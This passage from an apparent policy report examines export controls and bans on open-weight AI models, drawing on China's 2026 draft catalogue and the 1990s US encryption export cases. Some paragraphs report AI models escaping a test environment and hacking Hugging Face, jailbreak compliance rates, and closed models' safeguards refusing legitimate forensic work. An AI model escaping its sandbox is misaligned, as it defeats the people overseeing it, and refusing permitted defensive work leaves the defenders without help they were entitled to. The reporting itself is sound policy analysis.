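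A ranking does not measure danger, though. If American companies released ten better models next spring, a Chinese model could drop out of the top ten while remaining just as useful to an attacker. The ministry seems to accept this. Its spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). That promise suits a government that wants to protect a lead as well as one that fears misuse.

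The draft would also restrict models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and prohibit the export of those trained on the more sensitive "core data". It would prohibit the export of high-performing AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, and of AI technology for generating malicious code. For other agents, one threshold is the ability to coordinate 60 agents at once, and another is the ability to use 200 outside tools.

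#### What it would let through

The ministry counts it as an export when restricted technology moves out of China. Under this test, a foreigner who uses a restricted model through an API, a website or an app receives no technology, so online services need no licence. Small versions that run on a user's own device do not need one either. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, but the company would get its licence automatically if the servers were part of its own cloud.

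Publishing weights is also an export, but the spokesperson said that companies open-sourcing AI technology would get automatic licences, which let them export it practically as soon as they report it. The controls do not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 concludes that the controls would make no real difference to DeepSeek V4-Pro or to the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The exclusion would not apply to ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has kept it closed.

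The table compares the draft with American practice.

| Activity | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners use a closed model online | The June 2026 directive treated this as an export; the Commerce Department withdrew it after 18 days | No licence needed |
| A developer sends unpublished weights to a foreign customer | An export; the need for a licence depends on the destination and the recipient | Licence needed if the model is restricted |
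| A developer publishes weights for everyone | Outside the regulations once the weights are public | Automatic licence if the model is restricted; no export if it is prohibited |
| People pass on weights that are already public | Outside the regulations | Outside the controls |

In June, American officials cut off the only form of access that a developer can monitor and withdraw, using a body of law that does not cover published weights. The Chinese draft requires a licence before weights leave the country, the last point at which they can be controlled. So far, the ministry has chosen to grant that licence automatically.

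#### Registration before the final rule

The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but one part of the announcement took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any of the listed technologies. This requirement covers transfers of ownership to a foreign party, licences for use abroad and the sale of the technology's owner to a foreign buyer. The ministry can add further cases by notice. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and the requirement also applies to exports already under way.

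The provision on foreign buyers matters for the most-permissive-country argument because it closes a way out for a developer that dislikes its government's rule and might otherwise move. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

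Two leading developers registered within a week of the announcement. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure for open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. According to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), the registration covered some models MiniMax had recently released and some it expected to release.

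The industry mostly took this as good news. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) quotes the founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses, who said that small companies had held back because they had to guess where the legal limits were. If the founder is right, a formal export control may even increase Chinese releases, because cautious companies would know what they are allowed to do.

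No final catalogue appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the registration rule was still in force. The ministry is not known to have refused or delayed any release. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, although the model is well above the size threshold.

American restrictions may also delay some Chinese releases. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* reported in late November that GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 might slip to 2027 because of protections against distillation and American limits on advanced chips. Moonshot AI estimated that the time between its major releases could double. If that is right, American restrictions on what Chinese developers can obtain are delaying open-weight models more than any rule on what they may publish.

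### Before the first upload

A government can stop a first publication because it knows who holds the weights. Only the developer and perhaps a few partners have them, and the developer has staff, offices and bank accounts within reach of the law. After publication, punishing the developer might deter the next release, but it would not remove the copies already downloaded.

China has now built much of what it would need to stop an open-weight release. The spokesperson said registration is meant to show what companies want to export and to guard against potential risks. MiniMax registered models it had not yet released, so the ministry already knows about some releases in advance. If officials wanted to hold back the strongest models, they could remove them from the list for automatic licences without changing the rest of the system. A developer that published anyway would be breaking the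 law, but its weights would still be public.

American officials are less able to stop weights from being published. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a 30-day government review of models' cyber abilities before release, but the review is voluntary, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The Commerce Department could perhaps send a developer an "is informed" letter before it publishes, on the reasoning that weights are subject to the export regulations until they are public. The developer would reply that the exclusion for published material protects the act of publishing. No court appears to have decided the point, and the government would probably face the same free-speech objections it met over encryption.

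A government that can stop a release still cannot publish a model only for the countries it chooses. The Chinese ministry promises easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed. If China wanted to share a model with those members but not with the United States, the developers would have to send the weights privately, and any recipient could leak them, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA.

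## What does the 1990s fight over encryption exports show?

For most of the 1990s the United States tried to stop the export of software for strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Critics of controls on open-weight models often cite this episode, because the software spread around the world anyway and the government largely gave up. But the controls had real effects while they lasted, and encryption software differs from model weights in several ways that weaken the comparison.

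American agencies intercept foreign communications, and the government worried that encryption could make these unreadable. The State Department therefore put encryption software on the Munitions List, a catalogue of military goods that also covered tanks and body armour. Anyone who wanted to export the software needed a licence. According to Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, a licence was hard to get for any program that the government could not easily break.

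### PGP spreads abroad

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") to encrypt email. In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution saying that makers of communication systems should give the government a way to read people's messages. Zimmermann feared that a ban on software like PGP would follow, so he hurried to finish the program, without funding, and gave it away. A friend uploaded it to the internet on 6 June, which *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2021) gives as its release date. The resolution failed soon afterwards, but the fear of a ban had already led Zimmermann to release PGP sooner.

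PGP quickly spread overseas, and programmers from several countries helped improve it. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegal export. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a later court case, Zimmermann describes how customs officers detained and questioned him at an airport near Washington in November 1994. The investigation ended in January 1996 without charges.

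Zimmermann thought the publicity had made PGP more popular, but the investigation also frightened people. His 1995 preface thanks many contributors by name and omits Hal Finney, who had worked on version 2.0. Zimmermann later explained that he left Finney out because Finney lived where American prosecutors could easily reach him.

### The book and the floppy disk

The rules were much more lenient about printed code. In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code, the text that programmers write, for several strong encryption methods. The department said that anyone could export the book, but that a floppy disk with the same source code on it was a munition. Karn (2010) joked on his website, in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, that the government must think "foreigners can't type" the code in from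 the book.

Zimmermann used this difference. In March 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP as a $55 book, in a typeface that scanners could read. The press had asked the State Department in January to confirm that the book needed no licence, and had said it would publish if it heard nothing. At least a year later, the department had not answered.

In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of PGP 5.0 too. In *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Antonomasia (1997) reported that people had legally exported the books to Europe, scanned them and turned the pages back into computer files. Zimmermann later recalled exporting 5,000 pages of PGP code, in a remark that lopp reposted on the social network Nostr. Ordinary scanning software struggled with program text, so his team wrote their own tool and printed it at the front of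 the book.

The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. But Zimmermann had guessed that officials would find it politically difficult to ban exporting a book that anyone could find in a public library.

### Three lawsuits

Three Americans sued over the controls, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution therefore protects it.

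#### Karn

Karn lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the judge assumed for the sake of argument that the code on the disk was speech, then asked why the government wanted to restrict it. American courts rarely uphold a law that targets ideas. A law that has another target and restricts speech only as a side effect faces an easier test, known as intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important government interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The judge found that officials objected to what the disk could do, not to any idea on it, and that the control passed this test.

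Karn had also argued that the control was pointless because foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the internet. This was an early version of the most-permissive-country argument. The judge refused to consider this argument, saying that the president, not the courts, should decide whether a control is worth having.

Karn appealed, but the rules changed before the higher court decided the case. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Encryption software was no longer a munition, but Commerce denied it the exemption it gave other programs that were publicly available or that foreigners could already get elsewhere. Commerce also counted posting an encryption program online as an export unless the person who posted it kept foreigners out.

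The department can therefore withhold the exclusion that now covers published weights. It withheld the exclusion for encryption and could try to do the same for weights.

#### Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein won his court challenge to US export rules on encryption, but the ruling no longer has any legal force. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle, which filled less than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to protest that the rules covered encryption but not hash functions, a common mathematical tool. Snuffle showed how easily anyone could turn a hash function into encryption. The State Department said that Bernstein needed a licence to export the program and, at first, the academic paper about it.

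In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. A licence requirement was therefore a "prior restraint", meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraint than of almost any other limit on speech. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline after referring an application to the president, and nobody could challenge a final refusal in court.

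The majority called its decision narrow. It said that much software is not expressive, and it took no position on object code. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought that source code was mainly a tool and that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it.

That September the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the earlier opinion (Ninth Circuit, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules first. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the case ended in July 2003. By then the government had backed away from enforcing the rules Bernstein objected to, and the trial judge saw no live dispute to decide. Rozenshtein (2024) points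 out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that other courts have often cited the withdrawn opinion even though it is not binding.

#### Junger

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence to export the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share their ideas and methods with one another. Unlike the *Bernstein* opinion, this ruling still stands. In a comment in LinuxSecurity's *the bernstein cryptography case is dismissed*, Junger called it the leading case.

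But the judges did not strike down the controls. They said national security can outweigh free speech, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the relaxed rules. Their decision binds only the federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Courts can also ban code that they accept is speech, as the federal appeals court in New York did in 2001 with a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

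The Sixth Circuit said the government would have to prove that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". If an equally capable Chinese model were already free to download, the government would have trouble showing that a ban on an American release reduced any harm, though the judge in Karn's case would not have let a developer raise this point.

### What the controls achieved

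In January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted almost all restrictions on exporting encryption source code that was publicly available. Karn let his case lapse, saying he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes". No court had forced the change, but the government may have feared losing to Bernstein before the larger panel, and American software companies were complaining about lost foreign sales.

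By then the controls had remained in force for more than eight years after PGP's release, and for much of that time they restricted American companies. RSA Data Security, whose encryption was built into well-known office software, could not sell its best products overseas. Other firms made weaker versions for foreigners. The export version of Netscape's web browser used 40-bit keys, while Americans could have 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key to a message from the export version in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger computers. An intelligence agency could presumably do it much faster.

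Most people used whatever encryption came with their software and never installed PGP, so the controls probably left a good deal of foreign traffic readable for several years, although only the intelligence agencies know how much. But by 1991 the controls no longer kept strong encryption from anyone determined to have it.

The controls also led researchers to censor themselves, and the Ninth Circuit found evidence that companies avoided criticising the officials who decided on their licences. Software continued to support the weakened encryption after the rules that had produced it ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites, including American ones, into using the old export-strength keys.

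If weights followed the same pattern, a control on release would keep open models out of mainstream products for some years but do little to stop determined people from getting them. How closely weights would follow that pattern depends on how similar they are to encryption.

### How far weights resemble encryption

#### Who can make it

One programmer wrote the first version of the encryption program PGP, using methods published in academic journals. Programmers in dozens of countries could have written something similar, so foreigners would have had strong encryption even if the United States had enforced its export controls perfectly. But a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and only a few developers, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can make one. A government can identify those developers in advance, so controlling weights is more practical than controlling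 encryption was, provided that the American and Chinese governments both want to.

This holds only for the first release of a leading model. Once the weights are public, volunteers can adapt them cheaply, as they did with PGP.

#### What it takes to use it

PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, so the government had no hardware to restrict. The largest open-weight models need a rack of expensive chips, and a government can monitor or limit chip sales and rentals. Small models are much closer to PGP, since anyone with a good laptop can run one.

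#### Who benefits when everyone has it

Encryption mostly protects the people who use it. Human rights groups used PGP to shield witnesses in Burma and Guatemala, and the Ninth Circuit thought secure encryption might restore some of the privacy people had lost to electronic communication. Criminals and foreign armies could use the program too, but it gave them secrecy, not a means of attack.

A capable AI model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help an intruder find them, and defenders then have to repair every system before attackers reach it. Wide availability was therefore much less risky for encryption than it is for a model with strong cyber abilities. Controls can hurt defenders in both cases, though, as the weak encryption keys left over from the export rules did.

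#### Whether it fits in a book

Nobody could export a large model on paper, as Zimmermann did with PGP. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in four bits (half a byte), would take up 500 gigabytes. At about 3,000 characters, or 3,000 bytes, a page, printing it would take roughly 170 million pages, which would weigh more than 400 tonnes on double-sided paper. The table gives page counts for one real model and two invented ones, also at 3,000 bytes a page, alongside the page count for Snuffle and Zimmermann's own figure for PGP.

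| What someone prints | File size | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Snuffle | Tiny | Fewer than 4 |
| PGP source code | About 15 megabytes at most | About 5,000 |
| A model with 8 billion weights, at four bits each | 4 gigabytes | 1.3 million |
| A model with a trillion weights, at four bits each | 500 gigabytes | 170 million |
| Kimi K3, as released | 1.56 terabytes | 520 million |

These page counts are, if anything, too low, because weights are not text, and writing each byte as two ordinary characters would double them.

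All of Kimi K3 fits on a portable hard drive, so its size does not stop anyone from smuggling it. But the weights are too large to print as a book, so under rules like those of the 1990s, an American company could not use a book to export them legally. It also could not use one to show a judge that it was publishing something for people to read.

### Are weights speech?

A programmer could read PGP's source code, which was printed as a book, and follow what the program was doing, but a page of weights is only a list of numbers. Rozenshtein shows the difference by setting a toy model's source code beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python programming can understand the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean by looking at them. Rozenshtein argues that weights are instructions for a machine, like the object code on which the *Bernstein* majority took no position,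 and that publishing them is not speech in the constitutional sense.

But the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a digital rights group, told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment may limit what the government can do about open models. It also led a joint letter with Mozilla warning that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Scientists use computers to study weights, and they need the file to check or extend one another's findings.

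Rozenshtein replies that most people who download weights want to run the model, which was also Judge Nelson's argument about encryption. The *Bernstein* majority rejected that argument because expert witnesses had shown that cryptographers read and discuss source code. Nobody could say the same of model weights, which are a list of a trillion numbers. Rozenshtein also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*. Kerr wrote that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to someone, but that this does not make padlocks speech, because by that reasoning the First Amendment would cover everything.

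A stronger argument for protection is based on what a model writes. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a developer exercises editorial control when it chooses training data and sets a model's limits. If that is right, a law that kept people from using a model would restrict speech even if the weights were not speech. Rozenshtein accepts a similar argument for video games, which the government cannot ban even though nobody reads their object code. But people can use a closed model without having its weights, so a ban on publishing weights would still leave most of them with plenty of models to use. This objection is less convincing for users who need a private copy or want a model without the developer's restrictions.

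Lawyers disagree about how limits on releasing weights would fare in court. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considers a California bill that critics said would make it harder to distribute weights. Its writers disagreed about whether the bill was wise, but they all found the free-speech objection "quite weak". Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more doubtful about the government's chances and argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it little room to regulate open-weight models.

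#### Vagle's proposal

Vagle thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but proposes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026) that any scheme for licensing them include First Amendment protections anyway, so that licensing need not wait for an answer.

The encryption cases are a good guide to what such protections could look like. The Ninth Circuit drew on an older Supreme Court decision about film censorship, which set three conditions for a licensing scheme. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time. An applicant must be able to get a quick ruling from a judge. If the government wants to stop publication, it must itself go to court and prove its case, although judges have disagreed about whether this last condition always applies. A licensing scheme would also need clear criteria for refusal, since vague criteria were a major part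 of the problem in *Bernstein*.

A statute could meet these conditions by, for example, giving officials 30 days to test a model against published limits on cyber and biological abilities. The government would find it much harder to defend stopping a publication through a private letter with no public reasons or stated legal basis, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

The government could also try to justify a ban without such safeguards by pointing to an emergency. The *Bernstein* opinion quotes a test for national security cases under which publication must be certain to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". If weights are dangerous at all, the damage from publishing them would easily count as irreparable, because nobody can recall them. It would be harder to show that the damage is direct and immediate, since it would come later and through someone else's decision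 to misuse the model. The government did not make this argument in the encryption case.

Vagle's safeguards would make refusals slower and easier to overturn, and a developer that won in court could publish something that no later ruling could take back. But judges might strike down a scheme without them. If they did, the United States could become the most permissive capable country, even if its president and Congress wanted to restrict release and China had agreed to do the same.

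## Can a country keep out weights published abroad?

A government that cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights can still regulate companies and people on its own territory. It can order hosting platforms to delete the files, forbid cloud companies from running them, and punish anyone who keeps a copy. It can also sanction the developer. The United States considered several such measures after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, but by early December it appeared to have adopted none of them against the model.

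### Hosting platforms

American law can reach Hugging Face, which already removes some models. In June 2022 it shut off downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a 4chan board notorious for racist abuse. By then, people had downloaded it more than a thousand times. Afterwards, the instructions for one popular program for running models at home mentioned the removal and included links to a torrent and a direct download.

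A developer that deletes its own model may achieve even less. In August 2024 the company Runway took down its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. The licence let anyone redistribute the model, so volunteers uploaded a copy to Hugging Face. Programs that fetched the model from the old address failed until somebody updated it.

In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices over the leaked LLaMA weights. In response to one, the code-sharing site GitHub removed a short script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. That July Meta published the stronger Llama 2 for anyone to download, which left little reason to get copies of the first model taken down.

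To keep a model out, a platform would also have to recognise it. It can spot an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so every fine-tuned, compressed or merged version has a different one. To recognise those versions, the platform would have to compare the weights themselves or trust the uploader's description.

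In *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) worries instead that a ban covering all descendants of Chinese models would catch thousands adapted by developers with no connection to China's security services. Fedasiuk also cites the security company Protect AI, which had found 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 Hugging Face models by April 2025. If that many suspicious files can get onto the site, a disguised copy of a banned model probably could too.

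### Mirrors and Chinese platforms

Chinese developers commonly publish their models on both Hugging Face and its main Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. An American or European deletion order would have no force on ModelScope. Other governments could threaten Alibaba's business abroad, but the company would be very unlikely to delete a leading Chinese model on the US government's orders if the Chinese government wanted it to stay up.

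A government could instead tell internet providers to block ModelScope. China has done the equivalent to Hugging Face, which people in the mainland have generally needed a VPN to reach since 2023. Chinese developers still download American open-weight models from ModelScope or from hf-mirror.com, a site that passes on Hugging Face's files. Beijing has not tried hard to stop this, so we can't infer from it what a determined censor could do. But blocking one site does not keep out files that another site carries, and few democracies filter the internet as heavily as China does.

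The US government has no power over ModelScope, but the Chinese government does. If the two governments agreed that a model was too dangerous to circulate, they could have it removed from the two largest platforms on the same day. MacCarthy thinks such cooperation is feasible when the shared interest is narrow and technical, and points out that the two countries already work together against child abuse image networks and scam centres.

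Torrents would remain, but a torrent lasts only as long as somebody shares a complete copy. Plenty of people will share a 4-gigabyte model, but fewer will give up 1.56 terabytes of disk space for Kimi K3, especially if most of them cannot run it. Removing the largest models from the main platforms might therefore make them noticeably harder to find, although a single company or university with a copy of one could make it available again.

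### Cloud companies

Customers can run a model in the cloud in two ways. In a managed service, the cloud company loads the model and sells the answers, so it knows which model it is running. A ban could remove Kimi K3 from American companies' managed services within days. A customer can also rent a machine with the right chips and install any model on it. The cloud company then knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but to learn which model is running it would have to inspect the customer's files or memory, which many customers pay it to keep private.

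Fedasiuk opposes a ban but wants minimum safety standards for any model that American cloud providers distribute. The Commerce Department would set a pass mark on tests such as resistance to jailbreaks, and many Chinese models would fail. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used common jailbreaking techniques on DeepSeek R1, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for comparable American models. Fedasiuk accepts that criminals would still find such models elsewhere. But they can also buy details of unpatched software flaws on criminal forums, and nobody thinks that is a reason for Google or Amazon to host those details.

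Serious attackers sometimes use American hosts. Fedasiuk mentions Google researchers who found malware that requests code from Alibaba's Qwen models during an intrusion. Ukraine's computer emergency team described one such program in July 2025 and linked it to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The program sent its requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face's API. Russian intelligence could surely have run a Qwen model on its own servers, but it apparently chose the more convenient route. Hugging Face could have blocked those requests, though the hackers would probably have found another route quickly.

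Outside the United States, American influence over cloud providers comes mostly from chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from training models on rented chips, but a government that knows who is renting the chips could later ask what the renters are running on them.

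That influence ends where Chinese chips are available. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that by the day after the weights came out, Kimi K3 could run on an Alibaba cloud system based on the company's own chips and on a platform using Huawei chips. A customer turned away by every American cloud could therefore go to a Chinese one. Fedasiuk fears that even moderate compliance costs would push some ordinary developers the same way, towards hosts that do no safety screening.

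### Payment services

A payment company can put pressure on a site that offers open weights, but it cannot block the downloads, because they are free. Civitai, an American site where people share image models, lost its card processor in May 2025 in a dispute over explicit content. That same month, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, many of which existed to make sexual images of women without their consent.

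Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 publicly available models of real people, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since late 2022. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. If the two counts are comparable, about one in seven had reappeared on the largest alternative site within two months. The total number still available must be higher, because other sites and private archives also hold copies.

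Even so, a ban that forces most of the models off the site where they are easiest to get probably reduces their use, though nobody appears to have measured by how much. There seem to be no published figures comparing total downloads before and after the removal for Civitai, LLaMA, GPT-4chan or Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Penalties for possession

A government can also make it a crime to have the file. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence applies to anything "made or adapted" for that purpose, including information in electronic form, so it covers a fine-tuned model or a small file of extra weights.

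The definition works because an ordinary owner has no lawful use for such a tool, but a general model like Kimi K3 does have lawful uses. A possession offence for it would have to either cover every hospital, university and software company that had a copy or depend on what the owner meant to do with it. An offence that depended on intent would add little, because planning a cyberattack is already a crime.

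In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, US Senator Josh Hawley introduced a broad bill to prohibit the import of AI technology developed in China. Commentators pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's weights might count as importing them, and that the maximum penalty for an individual would be 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill.

Enforcement would be patchy in either case. A model that runs offline sends no traffic to detect, so the police would mostly find one when they seized a computer for some other reason. A possession offence is therefore most useful for adding a charge against people the police already suspect, and for deterring companies and curious amateurs.

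### MacCarthy and Peng

Peng is right that a ban would come too late to stop the first copies of published weights, because a government would need days or weeks to draft and issue it. Peng's claim that weights spread around the world in minutes is truer of small models than of large ones. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, a model with 8 billion weights at four bits each takes about five minutes to download and Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours, though some people have much faster connections.

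MacCarthy replies that a ban would still drive a dangerous model underground. That argument does not depend on stopping the first copies. The evidence from removals supports both Peng and MacCarthy. GPT-4chan and LLaMA stayed available, as Peng would expect, but most of Civitai's models of real people may not have moved to Hugging Face.

#### Ordinary companies

A ban would restrict ordinary companies the most, and for some risks they are the right target. A Chinese model might harm the company that uses it, for instance by writing insecure software. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek R1 up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Companies at risk of this harm would obey a ban, so it matters little that criminals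 would ignore it.

Keeping out foreign weights would burden the domestic companies that use them. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton to the Commerce Department cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models. It also names larger companies, including Airbnb, whose chatbot runs on Qwen.

Security teams could also lose a useful tool. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Uren recounts that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Closed developers could fix this problem by placing fewer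 restrictions on trusted defenders, but Hugging Face needed help that week and couldn't wait for such a change.

#### Attackers and foreign states

A ban would mainly stop attackers with little skill or patience. Someone who relies on a managed service might give up after losing access. But MacCarthy describes how a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. It is unclear from this account whether the answer would have worked, but if the model was running on a private machine, no ban on platforms could have prevented the exchange.

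A ban would not affect foreign states, since they have their own data centres and do not answer to the banning country's courts. Nor would it affect foreign criminals whose governments leave them alone. Even if a country kept every copy of Kimi K3 outside its borders, a hacker abroad could still use the model to break into one of its banks. The model's use abroad limits what a receiving country can do much more than torrents and mirrors do.

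MacCarthy would use access to the American market to win China's cooperation. If every model, open or closed, had to meet American safety requirements before companies could use it in the United States, China would have a reason to negotiate. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes a similar proposal and points out that China already requires domestic and foreign developers to pass a content review before offering their models to its public.

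Moonshot sells access to its models as well as publishing them, so it might well care about American customers. Access to the American market could therefore influence a developer like Moonshot before it publishes a model. But the Trump administration has given up some of this leverage, because its voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy.

### The American response to Kimi K3

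The debate in Washington began before Kimi K3. In 2025 a committee of several government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing (summarised in Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

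Two other plans failed. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) describes a possible executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked both. Kimi K3 later revived interest in restrictions, as did the departure of some of those officials.

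Moonshot denied the American accusation that it had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation against Chinese companies in general, according to CSET's translation of its reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The U.S. administration said it still supported open-weight models. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials distinguished ordinary distillation from covert, industrial-scale copying, which would let them punish Chinese companies without restricting open models as such.

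#### The industry letters

American companies objected quickly. A group of 179 start-ups told the administration that cutting off foreign models would act as "a tax on intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. A separate letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), was published on 24 July and contained the warning about driving innovation overseas. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and more than 270 a day later.

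The letter concedes that open weights carry real risks but argues against prohibiting them because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

The signatories matter as much as the argument because they include the platforms and clouds through which the government would have to enforce a ban. Among them are Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and CoreWeave, along with smaller hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks. These companies would have to obey a lawful order, but they earn money from open models and could challenge the order in court.

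Anthropic did not sign. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* treats such a crackdown as an indirect way to remove Anthropic's main open competitors.

#### What each measure would do

Adding Kimi K3's developer to the US Entity List would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling it controlled goods, but would not forbid Americans to download the model. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face could still use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July hack. A listing might, however, frighten companies into dropping a model, and Axios' sources expected that kind of pressure to work better than an outright ban.

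Treasury sanctions would go further, because they can bar Americans from doing any business with a company. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that Kimi K3's licence requires a company selling the model as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. A large American host could not sign one with a company under full sanctions, so it would lose the right to offer the model. People with private copies would not need Moonshot's cooperation.

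A legal exception might also limit sanctions. The emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether the exception covers model weights.

The Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains would be the most direct way to restrict American companies that host foreign models. The department used these powers in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and in 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in connected cars. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests using them to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models, once the government has published test results that justify a ban.

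| Measure | Whom it would bind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order on security and liability | American companies that host Chinese models | Not issued |
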